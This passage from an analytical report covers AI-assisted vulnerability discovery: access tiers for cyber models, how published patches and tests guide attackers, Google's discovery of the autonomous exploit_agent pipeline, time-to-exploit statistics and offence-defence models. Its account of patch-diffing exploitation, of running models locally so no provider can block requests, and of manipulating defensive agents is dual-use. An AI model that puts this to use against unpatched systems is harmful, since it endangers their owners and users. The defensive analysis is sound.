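a × u × h > (1 − a) × b.

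Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of people requesting exploits are attackers, half of those attackers have no alternative, and each exploit they get does 1,000 units of harm. Refusing everyone prevents an average of 5 units of harm per request, so it makes sense if an exploit is worth less than about 5 units to a defender. If downloadable models gave 90% of attackers an alternative, refusing would prevent only 1 unit. If half still had no alternative but identity checks cut the share of attackers to 0.1%, refusing would prevent 0.5 units, and the laboratory should probably answer the people who pass the checks.

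Moussouris and Saxe in effect argue that u is small and getting smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI try to reduce a, and the possibility of reuse makes h large. For checking patches, b is small if the flaw is a memory error, but it is larger for ranking flaws and for testing whether a company's defences hold. The model doesn't work for web flaws, since a laboratory can't refuse the exploit without refusing the reproducer. These differences favour tiers over a single rule. Blue and Defense Access should readily allow reproducers, even where that means allowing some web exploits.

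The tiers also give a few companies considerable power over everyone else's security work. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### The rules in December 2026

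In July Moussouris predicted that most organisations that need AI's help would never qualify for Mythos. The rules have since loosened. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October, and all include the recent Mythos models. An individual researcher or open-source maintainer on a paid plan can apply for Defense Access with an identity document and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

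A maintainer working alone still can't get Anthropic's help with exploits, because only organisations can apply for Red Team Access. An in-house team must provide evidence of its organisation's security programme and its own skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for Specialized Access. The activities banned at every tier include extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock services offline.

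From 15 December, organisations with Defense Access will have to use logins that resist phishing and will no longer be able to connect through API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model. These rules address the theft of access, not the use of a false identity to obtain it.

OpenAI allows individuals to apply for Red as well as Blue, and requires hardware security keys on individual accounts. Its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Red customers on 5 November. Some researchers still complain that Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers with downloaded models, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI has also begun looking for flaws itself on behalf of people without access. It spent $1.2 million running GPT-6 Cyber on the Linux kernel and prepared patches for 948 potential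 flaws, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. The kernel's developers don't have to qualify for access to get this help, but OpenAI chooses which projects receive it.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, though its existing models remain available. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was because its safeguards weren't yet strong enough to prevent misuse. Unlike refusals and access tiers, which block particular kinds of work, a pause withholds the whole model, including its ability to write and check patches. Defenders who depend on general releases will therefore have to wait for help with patches, even if they would never have asked for an exploit.

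## How a published patch helps attackers

A patch is one of the most useful guides an attacker can have, and access rules for AI models don't cover it. Anyone who can get an update can compare the new program with the old one, and the changed lines usually show where the flaw is. In the picture viewer, the only difference would be a new line that rejects any file whose stored caption length is larger than 64. An attacker who had never heard of the flaw would now know which field of the file to change and which values to try, and every viewer without the update would still accept such a file.

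### From a patch to an exploit

In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tested whether their tools, given a program and its patched version, could automatically produce an exploit for the flaw the patch fixed. The tools succeeded for five Microsoft programs, using patches from Windows Update. In many cases they took minutes or less.

When a patch adds a missing check, the attacker needs to find an input that P accepts and P′ rejects. In the viewer, any otherwise valid picture with a stored length n greater than 64 will do.

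Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that the tools did not produce working exploits. They automated, in certain cases, one of the many steps from a patch to a working exploit. On this account, their output was closer to reproducers, and a skilled person still had to carry out the remaining steps.

AI agents can now do much of the rest. On ExploitBench, where models start with the patch, Claude Mythos Preview exploited about half of the flaws to run its own code. ControlPlane's *How LLMs Are Ending The Attacker-Defender Stalemate* describes a cheaper experiment by the researcher Sean Heelan. Two older models wrote more than 40 exploits for one flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, mostly in under an hour and for about $30 a run. That figure is only a rough guide to what an exploit costs once an attacker has found the flaw, because the flaw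 was a zero-day, so the models weren't working from a patch, and QuickJS is much simpler than a browser's JavaScript engine.

In a case from late August 2026, attackers were already using two flaws in PaperCut, which offices use to manage printers, when the flaws became public. Infobae's *Google detectó hackers que usan IA para fabricar ataques* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress and other researchers then used language models to build working exploits in less than a day. Four days after the disclosure, another company reported that an attacker, probably also using AI, was attacking hundreds of organisations.

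### Google's discovery of exploit_agent

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) describes a system that turns patches into attacks without human involvement. Google's researchers found the software, exploit_agent, on a server left open to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, it ran around the clock, comparing the versions of popular website software from before and after each announced fix. It then wrote an attack and launched it at sites that still ran the old version. Some of its language models ran on the operator's own computers, where no AI company could block requests.

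Ten weeks earlier, Google had said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). Google explains that finding an unknown flaw takes a broad search, while an agent working from a patch has much less to read. Infobae lists this material as the two versions of the code, the release notes, published research and any proof-of-concept code.

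The server also held data stolen from victims, which suggests some of the attacks worked, although the operator may have broken in by other means. However, Hindustan Times reports that language models sometimes give attackers invented details and even targets that don't exist. These systems also generate a lot of traffic that defenders can detect.

Google's statements differ on how far this has gone. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, which also promotes the company's defensive products, treats the change as complete. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated attacks of this kind in three to six months. Both can be true, because attacking a website through a known flaw is much simpler than working through a company's whole network.

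### Regression tests as a leak

Open-source projects usually publish their regression tests, including any made from reproducers, alongside the code. If the viewer's maintainer publishes the file with the stored length of 500, an attacker no longer has to work out how to build a picture that reaches the copying step. The attacker can also use the file to confirm that a test copy of the viewer is vulnerable.

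The test published with a patch for a path traversal can already be used as the attack, but a patch for a memory error leaves most of the attacker's work still to do, as the low success rates on ExploitGym showed.

AI also makes it less useful to keep a test secret. P2Patch made reproducers from written descriptions alone, and reproducing and patching a flaw cost about $2. An attacker who can also read the fix should find reproducing the flaw easier. Withholding the test might cost that attacker a few dollars for a simple flaw, and more for one that needs rare hardware or a complicated setup.

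Publishing an incomplete fix can do more damage than publishing a test. The change draws attention to the flawed code, and an attacker can then look for what the fix missed. Anyone who read the 2016 fix for plexus-utils could have noticed that it compared the two paths character by character. An attack exploiting that comparison would have worked even against people who installed the patch on the first day. Developers should search for bypasses before a release, while they still have a head start on anyone who learns of the flaw from the patch. They can run the reproducers and attacks in private, so thorough verification doesn't require publishing anything that helps an attacker.

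### What secrecy costs users

People who found a flaw once commonly published a proof of concept along with the details. According to Errata Security, this angered people who were attacked before they could patch. Projects now have several ways to hold information back, and each has a drawback.

A project can release the fix and add the test to its public collection weeks later. The delay mainly affects people who maintain their own versions of the program, such as Linux distributors who adapt fixes to older releases, because it is harder to tell whether an adapted fix works without the test. Another developer could also undo the fix by accident, and no public test would fail. The project can share the test privately with distributors, but each extra recipient increases the risk of a leak.

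Under an embargo, everyone who knows about a flaw keeps quiet until an agreed date, so that the patch is ready when the details come out. Meanwhile, users run vulnerable software without knowing it. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, used to give developers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the patch. The team no longer thinks those periods are safe. In November it announced a 30-day deadline, partly because AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same bug.

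A short embargo can expire before a difficult repair is ready. The PHP2Shell fixes took ten weeks, so a strict 30-day deadline would have made the first flaw public almost six weeks before the patch. Even under the longer embargo, Hindustan Times reports that a video of an attack and an early copy of the fixed code were public before the official release, so attackers could start comparing versions before most users had a patch to install.

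Developers can also fix a flaw silently, by publishing the change without mentioning security. A system like exploit_agent, which looked for announced fixes, might miss the change, but an attacker could have an AI model examine every change to a popular program. If the attacker found the flaw this way, users would be exposed for longer, because a company that installs urgent security updates first would leave a routine-looking update until later.

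### Mandiant's figure of minus seven days

Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, measures it from the patch. If a patch comes out on 10 March, the time to exploit is five days if the first known attack was on 15 March and −9 days if it was on 1 March. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports an average of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025.

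Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a Mandiant guide, takes this to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists. The average doesn't support so strong a reading, because a few very early attacks can make it negative. Suppose attackers used two flaws 75 days before the patch and eight others ten days after it. The average is

(2 × (−75) + 8 × 10) / 10 = −7 days,

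even though 80% of the attacks began after the patch.

The average also leaves out flaws with no known attack, since they have no date of first attack. If attackers ever used only one flaw in 100, those ten would come from a total of 1,000, and attackers would have used only two of the 1,000 before a patch. The real share of flaws used before a patch may be similar. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in use during 2025, and nearly 40,000 flaws had become public by October of that year.

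Zero-days still do a great deal of harm. The three flaws that attackers used most in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days. But the first attack on a flaw may cause only a small part of the damage. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patch, and three more did afterwards. Because exploitation began before the patch, the flaw counts as negative in the average time from patch to exploitation, yet a prompt update would have protected many organisations from the later groups.

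Other counts vary widely with the method. ControlPlane reports that, according to the Zero Day Clock project, 67.2% of exploited flaws in 2026 had an attack ready by the day of disclosure. VulnCheck counts more conservatively and finds that about 29% were attacked within a day of disclosure.

Neither Mandiant's average time to exploit of −7 days nor its fall from 63 days is good evidence about AI. *M-Trends 2026*, which reports the figure, says breaches in 2025 were not a direct result of AI (Kutscher, 2026). The decline also began long before language models could write exploits. Attackers who compare patched code with the earlier version can't push the average below zero unless a fix leaks early, because they have nothing to compare until the fix exists. They affect the many flaws that nobody attacks until after the patch.

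### How installation delay adds up

Suppose an exploit is ready E days after the patch comes out and an organisation installs the patch after I days. If I is larger than E, the organisation is exposed for

I − E days.

The table compares an exploit that takes 30 days to write with one that takes a single day. The last two columns use an illustrative 1% chance of a break-in on each exposed day.

| Patch installed after | Days exposed, 30-day exploit | Days exposed, one-day exploit | Chance of a break-in, 30-day exploit | Chance of a break-in, one-day exploit |
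|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 30 days | 0 | 29 | 0% | 25% |
| 90 days | 60 | 89 | 45% | 59% |

Faster exploits raise the risk most for the organisation that patches once a month. It used to finish patching just in time, and now it has a one in four chance of a break-in. The organisation that takes 90 days was already in serious danger. If AI then cut the time to write an exploit from one day to one hour, nobody's exposure would grow by more than a day, so at that point installation delay matters far more than further speedups.

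In practice, the daily risk can jump when a mass campaign starts, as it did four days after the PaperCut disclosure. For a zero-day, E is negative. If attackers started seven days before the patch, the three organisations would be exposed for 10, 37 and 97 days, and installing the patch quickly could shorten only the exposure after its release.

### Trailing-edge organisations

Many organisations are far from meeting a three-day schedule. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call them "trailing-edge". They run old software, employ too few security staff and install patches late. Leading-edge organisations, such as the largest technology companies, take security risks seriously and can change their defences quickly. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and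 only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable bet. An attack used to need skilled people at many stages, and there were far fewer such people than vulnerable companies. The police also sometimes caught them, so a small company with little worth stealing could expect attackers to leave it alone.

AI undermines that bet. It lowers the cost of each additional attack, as Zhuo and colleagues also argue, so companies that weren't worth attacking become targets. It also lets attackers produce exploits sooner, so a company that learns to patch as fast as today's best defenders will still be too slow.

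Trailing-edge organisations can't easily respond at the same speed, because they haven't automated the urgent work. Someone has to notice the patch, test it, choose a time to restart the server and fix anything that breaks. An AI model that writes perfect patches in minutes is little help to a company that won't install them until next month. Murphy and Stone therefore object to analyses of the offence-defence balance that assume defenders will respond to a growing threat by spending more.

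Events in 2026 support much of this. ARTEX, a free AI hacking kit that appeared in July, lets people with little technical skill attack several organisations at once. The FBI says that in some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed vulnerabilities, but much faster and on a larger scale.

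The prediction could still be too pessimistic for some small companies, because even cheap break-ins won't always be profitable. The noise AI tools make should also help defenders, although trailing-edge companies often lack the software to detect it.

Murphy and Stone want these companies to patch faster and use more resilient software, and want governments to encourage them to modernise. Companies tend to increase security spending only after a successful attack, and they rarely pay for the harm to customers whose data leaks. Left to themselves, many will probably spend too little, so there is a stronger case for government pressure than for more advice.

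### Automatic updates and blocking rules

Automatic updates help most where nobody is available to install patches. They can cut a 30-day delay to a day or two without new staff. In May 2026 India's cybersecurity agency asked organisations to fix flaws already under attack on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. If attackers need a day to build an exploit from a patch, an organisation that meets this target is never exposed to attacks derived from the patch, but few organisations could meet it by hand every time.

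Developers usually send an automatic update to some machines before others, so that a faulty one doesn't break every machine at once. Brumley and colleagues pointed out in 2008 that this lets an attacker who receives the patch early attack machines that are still waiting for it. A rollout over two weeks gives a one-day exploit up to 13 days to work. A rollout over a few hours removes that delay, but a bad update reaches everyone before anyone notices. The choice depends on the machine, since a home computer can usually update at once but a hospital may need to test the patch first.

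Some machines have no update to install. In October 2026 a cyberattack disabled refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. Danfoss, which made the systems, said most were older models that no longer received patches.

A temporary blocking rule can protect such a machine if its traffic passes through a filter that rejects requests that look like an attack before they reach the program. Czarniak recommends this kind of inspection for public-facing applications, with strict checks on the form of incoming data. For example, a website that makes thumbnails from uploaded pictures could refuse any file with a stored caption length above 64. An administrator can add the rule in minutes without changing the program, even before a patch exists.

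Like a patch, a blocking rule can overfit the known attack. It can also reject files that customers need, and it won't stop a malicious picture that arrives by a route the filter doesn't cover, such as a memory stick. Defenders can use a reproducer to check that the rule works, and variants to see how easily an attacker could get around it.

Even an imperfect rule can usefully reduce the risk before a patch is installed. A rule that stopped 80% of attacks from the first day would cut the chance of a break-in from 25% to about 6% for the organisation that patches after 30 days. That is still three times the risk it would face if it installed the patch after three days without a rule. A trailing-edge company may have nobody to write the rule, so its best hope is often a hosting provider that applies one for all its customers.

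## Models of the balance between attack and defence

AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits, but it also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. To weigh these effects against each other, researchers borrow a concept from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs:

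balance = (cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory) / (cost of the forces the defender has deployed).

If an invader must spend $3 million to defeat an army that cost $1 million, the balance (the attacker's cost divided by the defender's) is 3, which favours defence. For software, the attacker's goal might be to run code on a company's server. If a break-in costs $20,000 and the company spends $1 million on security, the balance is 0.02.

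A low number doesn't mean that the company will suffer a break-in. The company's $1 million also keeps out other attackers, and the break-in may not be worth $20,000 to anyone. The costs are also hard to measure. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) mentions cost estimates for offensive operations that differ by a factor of a million. He adds that people also use the term "offence-defence balance" for the damage attacks do, the power they give one country over another, or the inconvenience of defence, such as remembering thirty passwords. If attacks became cheaper but did less damage, people could reasonably disagree about which way the balance had moved.

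### Skill and organisation

Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that technology alone doesn't determine whether cyberspace favours attack or defence, though many policymakers assume it favours attack. She accepts that large systems give attackers an advantage, because if both sides are looking for randomly scattered flaws, the defender is unlikely to find and patch them all before the attacker finds one to use.

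But organisations can shift the balance between attack and defence. Developers can check for common errors before a release, and administrators can keep scanning their systems and installing updates. Defenders also have complete access to their own systems, while attackers have only a few ways in. Two companies that run the same software can therefore face different balances. Slayton attributes most failures of defence so far to poor management.

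The balance also depends on the attacker's goal. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. She estimates that it cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers had to know how the plant's engineers controlled the pressure in the centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such knowledge without writing it down, so the attackers needed human spies and couldn't rely on stealing files.

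Stuxnet is a single, unusual case. Most criminals have simpler goals, such as copying a customer database or locking a company's files until it pays. Slayton also found that skilled labour made up most of the cost on both sides, and AI is now making some of that labour much cheaper. This is compatible with her argument that skill and organisation decide the balance, but it changes who can afford the skill. Organisation is harder to buy. For example, a small company can rent a model with more expertise in its servers than its staff have, but still have nobody with the authority to restart them.

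### Why growth on both sides can change the balance

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance can depend on how much each side spends, not only on the ratio. Some definitions assume that only the ratio matters, so if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million should be just enough to defeat one who spends $2 million. But a wall along half of a border does little good, because an invader can go around it. Finishing the wall doubles the cost but much more than doubles the protection.

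They apply the same idea to zero-days. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. Each side searches at random, and the defender patches everything it finds. The attacker can then expect to hold

A × (N − D) / N

flaws that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws in total, the results for equal effort are:

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws only the attacker has found |
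|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both put little effort into searching for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. When both search a great deal, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

The formula also gives a version of Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio of the attacker's cost to the defender's. To expect one usable zero-day, the attacker has to find N / (N − D) flaws. With 100 flaws in total, the attacker needs two if the defender has found 50, ten if the defender has found 90, and all 100 if the defender has found 99. If each find costs both sides the same, the ratio rises from 0.04 to 0.11 and then to about 1. Most of the defender's gain therefore comes from the flaws found after the first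 90.

The pattern holds only if a flaw that both sides find is useless to the attacker and the defender can cover nearly everything. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. An interceptor can miss, and a warship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many attacking missiles get through, however many each side has. Software can behave the same way if patches often fail.

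### A worked example with 100 flaws

The following model is only an illustration. It differs from Garfinkel and Dafoe's in that flaws get harder to find as the search goes on, and the defender may fail to fix the ones it finds.

A program has 100 flaws. With effort k, each side finds a share

x = 1 − e^(−k),

where e is about 2.718. An effort of 0.69 finds half of the flaws, and an effort of 3 finds 95%. Let r be the share of the defender's finds that it truly fixes, which means that the patch works and is running on the machine the attacker wants to reach. The number of flaws that the attacker has found and can still use is

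100 × x × (1 − r × x).

The first x is the share the attacker finds, and the bracket is the chance that the defender hasn't fixed a given flaw.

| Effort k on each side | Share found | Open flaws if all finds are fixed | If 80% are fixed | If 50% are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 17 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 25 | 30 | 37 |
| 1 | 63% | 23 | 31 | 43 |
| 2 | 86% | 12 | 27 | 49 |
| 3 | 95% | 5 | 23 | 50 |

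If the defender fixes everything it finds, the number of open flaws peaks at 25 and then falls to about 5. If it fixes only half, the number rises towards 50 and never falls. The peak comes at x = 1 / (2r). Since x can't be more than 1, the number starts to fall only if r is above one half. As both sides search harder, the number approaches 100 × (1 − r).

Better search tools can therefore help either attackers or defenders, depending on what happens after flaws are found. A defender that fixes 80% of the flaws it finds eventually benefits, but only slightly, because 20 of 100 flaws stay open even when it has found them all.

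The table assumes that the attacker and defender make equal effort, but the trailing-edge companies that Murphy and Stone describe may never reach the later, defensive part of the curve. If the attacker's effort is 3 and the defender's is zero, 95 flaws are open.

The model also has only one attacker. If ten attackers each search independently with an effort of 0.69, they find almost every flaw between them. A lone defender who makes the same effort and fixes every flaw it finds still has 50 flaws open to at least one attacker, twice as many as before. Ten defenders who share what they find get the same advantage over a single attacker.

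Other omissions matter too:

- **Timing.** The model counts a flaw as harmless once the defender fixes it, even if the attacker found it first and used it for a month.
- **Severity.** It counts a flaw that closes the picture viewer the same as one that gives an attacker control of the computer.
- **Exploits.** It treats every flaw the attacker finds as usable, although many memory flaws never lead to a working exploit.
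- **Chains.** It counts flaws one at a time, but Stuxnet used four zero-days in Windows. If an attack needs four particular flaws and each has an even chance of being open, it works only about 6% of the time.

The last point favours defenders with several layers of protection, but attackers can often replace a missing link with another flaw. Lohn warns in an op-ed, summarised in CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), that layered defences may break down against AI-assisted attackers who adapt and work on a large scale.

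### Does the supply of flaws run out?

A program that never changes has a finite number of flaws, but there could be so many that removing a few hundred makes no practical difference. Defenders would then stay on the part of the curve where extra searching helps attackers.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs that the supply of undiscovered flaws in a piece of software was shrinking, in which case people should find fewer over time. His data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. This doesn't prove that the supply stayed the same, because the rate could also stay constant if more people joined the search while the flaws became harder to find.

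*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found that vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD were being depleted. The following year, Ozment and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data and found that depletion began later in the system's life and went more slowly than the first study had predicted. OpenBSD's developers put unusual emphasis on security, so depletion may take longer still in other projects.

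The overlap between two parties' finds is also evidence of how many flaws exist. In the model, if the defender has found 20% of all the flaws, it should also have found about 20% of those the attacker has found. If two independent searches find a and b flaws, with c in common, the total is roughly a × b / c. For example, if each search finds 50 flaws and 25 are shared, the total is about 100. If only two are shared, the total is about 1,250, and each search has found only about 4% of them.

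Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to find a flaw that a defender has found, so patching it does little to reduce the supply of flaws available to attackers. A reader objected that, in his experience, other people tended to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a 2017 RAND study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, as the most sophisticated analysis at the time. It supports Rescorla's view that rediscovery is rare, but they don't consider it conclusive.

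AI may have made rediscovery more common. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people who each work in their own way. The PHP2Shell flaw, which three teams found within nine days, fits this prediction, although one famous case can't show how common rediscovery is.

When attackers and defenders find more of the same flaws, defenders benefit, as long as they also run the tools and fix what they find. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws, and the defender fixes all 50 of its own. If the searches are independent, they share 25 flaws, which leaves the attacker with 25. If they share 40, the attacker has only ten left. But the extra overlap also makes the total number of flaws look smaller than it is. The formula that estimates the total from the overlap gives about 63 (50 × 50 / 40) instead of 100, so two parties using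 similar AI models could wrongly conclude that they had found nearly all the flaws.

### New code and old flaws

Real programs keep changing, and developers add flaws as they write new code. Suppose they add n flaws a year, while the defender removes a share r × x of those present. The total settles at the point where the two are equal:

number of flaws = n / (r × x).

If software gains 20 new flaws a year, and a defender each year finds half of the existing flaws and fixes half of those it finds, the total eventually settles at 80. Doubling either the share found or the share fixed cuts this to 40, and doubling both cuts it to 20. If AI also doubles the number of new flaws each year, that cancels the effect of one of these doublings.

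There are good reasons to expect more new flaws. Lohn predicts that AI will leave defenders with more code and services to protect, and that some of this code will be harder for people to understand. Software written on demand by AI is generally full of vulnerabilities, according to the security expert Bruce Schneier's April 2026 essay *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security). He blames both the models and their users, who often know little about security.

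AI could also reduce the supply of vulnerabilities. Schneier thinks tools for finding flaws will make it easier to train models to write secure code, and expects developers to search for flaws routinely before they release a program. Lohn points out that AI could rewrite insecure old code, tedious work that people rarely have time for. Small open-source projects would benefit most, because large companies already employ people to do it.

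If a few models write most of the world's software, they may repeat the same mistakes everywhere. An attacker who learned one model's habits could look for the same flaw in thousands of unrelated programs. Lohn replies that the industry already shares a lot of code, and that developers could tell a model to vary its methods. However, varying the code also makes it harder for one patch to fix every copy of a mistake.

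Schneier sees a security advantage in software written for one user, because an outside attacker usually has no copy to study. If the owner soon deletes the program, its flaws disappear too. But he accepts that many such programs will stay in use for years, and that attackers can download any that people upload to shared libraries.

### Who gains more from faster discovery

Defenders have some advantages in searching for vulnerabilities, because they have the source code and can start before the program is public. Lohn adds that if capable attacking agents become widely available, defenders can use them to test a product before release and hold it back if the risk is too high. Slayton says that attack and defence need very similar skills, and recommends that organisations attack their own systems under controlled conditions.

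Developers' advantage from having the source code may not last. Schneier expects AI to become good enough to find flaws in commercial programs by examining the copy that customers receive. Developers would still have a head start on new releases, but not on software already in use.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a think tank, concludes that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them do more defensive work and respond to attacks in real time. It warns that this may change as the most capable models become more expensive to run, because a rich attacker can concentrate on a few valuable targets. For example, a company with $100,000 to protect 200 systems can spend $500 on each, while an attacker with the same budget can spend it all on one.

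Defenders can partly overcome this by sharing the cost. Thousands of companies use the same libraries, so one thorough search can protect them all. Schneier argues that this could make defence much cheaper, but only if defenders share what they find. Attackers already spread their costs by using one exploit against many targets. Sharing also does little to protect software a company writes for itself, which other companies have no reason to check.

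Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, reach a different conclusion from CNAS. They judge that AI had affected attack more than defence, and expect it to help attackers more in the short term. Much of their evidence concerns attacks on people, including studies in which social engineering (tricking people into giving access) rose by 135% and voice phishing by 260% after ChatGPT came into use. These figures don't show that AI caused the whole increase, and they are weak evidence about software flaws. Most of the AI attacks on software that Guo and colleagues found were still research demonstrations, but Google's discovery of exploit_agent showed that this finding is now out of date.

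They think the balance could eventually favour defenders if defenders build security into new systems, use AI at every stage of defence and get access to new models before attackers do. Their forecast therefore depends partly on the access rules that companies and governments choose.

### Who gains more from faster repair

Guo and colleagues found that defenders already used AI widely to detect threats but not to triage or repair flaws. In the model, using AI for detection raises the chance of noticing an attack without raising r.

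Lohn sees a bigger opportunity for AI in testing patches than in writing them, because patches usually take longer to install than to write. An AI model with information about how a company's systems fit together could predict whether a patch would break something, which could give administrators a reason to install it sooner. Schneier similarly suggests testing patches in an AI-generated copy of the company's systems, though the copy may leave out the part that a patch breaks.

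The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* attributes defenders' slow adoption of AI to bureaucracy, because security departments often concentrate on complying with rules and have slow, expensive approval processes. Attackers don't need such approvals, so the article predicts that they will benefit first. In the longer term it predicts an advantage for defenders, partly because security companies can train defensive models on large amounts of data from their customers' networks. Those models would help most with detecting attacks and would not speed up patch approval.

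Some old devices will never be patched. Schneier mentions internet-connected cameras and industrial equipment whose makers have no security team to write a patch. If AI can find flaws in these devices but nobody can repair them, he expects attackers to concentrate on them. Blocking rules may then be the only protection. Hardware flaws raise a similar problem, since a software fix may slow the machine so much that its owner prefers to accept the risk.

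Once an attacker is inside a network, defenders may have the better AI. Lohn explains that defenders can give their agents as much computing power and information as they like. An attacker's agent has to either run on the victim's machines without attracting attention or send data to a larger model outside, which can also give it away. This advantage doesn't apply to the search for flaws, which attackers can do on their own computers.

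Defensive agents also create a new weakness. An attacker who manipulates one may not need a software flaw, because the agent already has permission to disconnect machines or delete files. Schneier isn't sure anyone will ever solve this problem. Companies can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve drastic actions, but they then lose some of the speed they installed the agent for.

Lohn concludes that AI will help attack in some respects and defence in others, and that there is no single answer overall. In the worked example, the same improvement in discovery helps defenders who fix most of what they find and harms those who don't, which suggests why general arguments can't settle the question.

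### Patch verification in the model

Patch verification affects the model through r, the share of finds that are truly fixed. If developers write a patch for every flaw they find, then

r = (share of patches that are complete) × (share that are installed).

In the earlier example, 40% of patches were incomplete and an attacking agent caught 70% of those. If developers properly repair the ones it catches, the share of complete patches rises from 60% to 88%. The table shows how many of the 100 flaws stay open after both sides have found everything.

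| Patches searched for bypasses | Installed | Truly fixed (r) | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 42% | 58 |
| Yes | 70% | 62% | 38 |
| No | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Yes | 100% | 88% | 12 |

With 70% of patches installed, searching for bypasses raises r from below one half to above it. Better discovery tools on both sides then eventually reduce the number of open flaws, whereas without the search they only increase it. Verification also closes more flaws when more patches are installed, 28 instead of 20.

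Finding more flaws is a poor substitute for searching patches for bypasses. Suppose the attacker has found every flaw, the defender has found 95%, and r is 42%. About 60 flaws are then open. Raising the defender's discovery to 99% would reduce that number by less than two, while keeping it at 95% and searching its patches for bypasses would reduce it by almost 19.

These figures exaggerate the benefit for two reasons. The model treats an incomplete patch as no patch, although such a patch stops the known attack and forces attackers to look for another. The starting rate of 40% is also much higher than the 7% that Li and Paxson found for fixes released by people. At 7%, with 70% installed, even perfect verification would cut the number of open flaws only from 35 to 30, and installing every patch would do far more.

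Finding a bypass with a reproducer has the same effect on r as finding it with a working exploit, as long as developers then repair the cause. If developers only "patch the exploit", as CSET calls it, they record more successful patches but r does not change.

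## What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show

Better search tools can help attackers or defenders, so it takes measurements to tell which side has gained so far. The most detailed figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group, whose *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws that became public, and flaws that attackers used, between January 2025 and August 2026. In its review of 2025, the group counted a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public. It relied on its own investigations and on outside reports it considered reliable, so its counts include only attacks that somebody noticed.

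### More attacks, mostly after the patch

The number of newly published flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the number that attackers used as 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Only about one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026 had a known attack.

| Flaws that attackers used, per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
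|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | about 3 | about 7 |
| Flaws with Google's high-risk rating | 2.3 | 9.4 |

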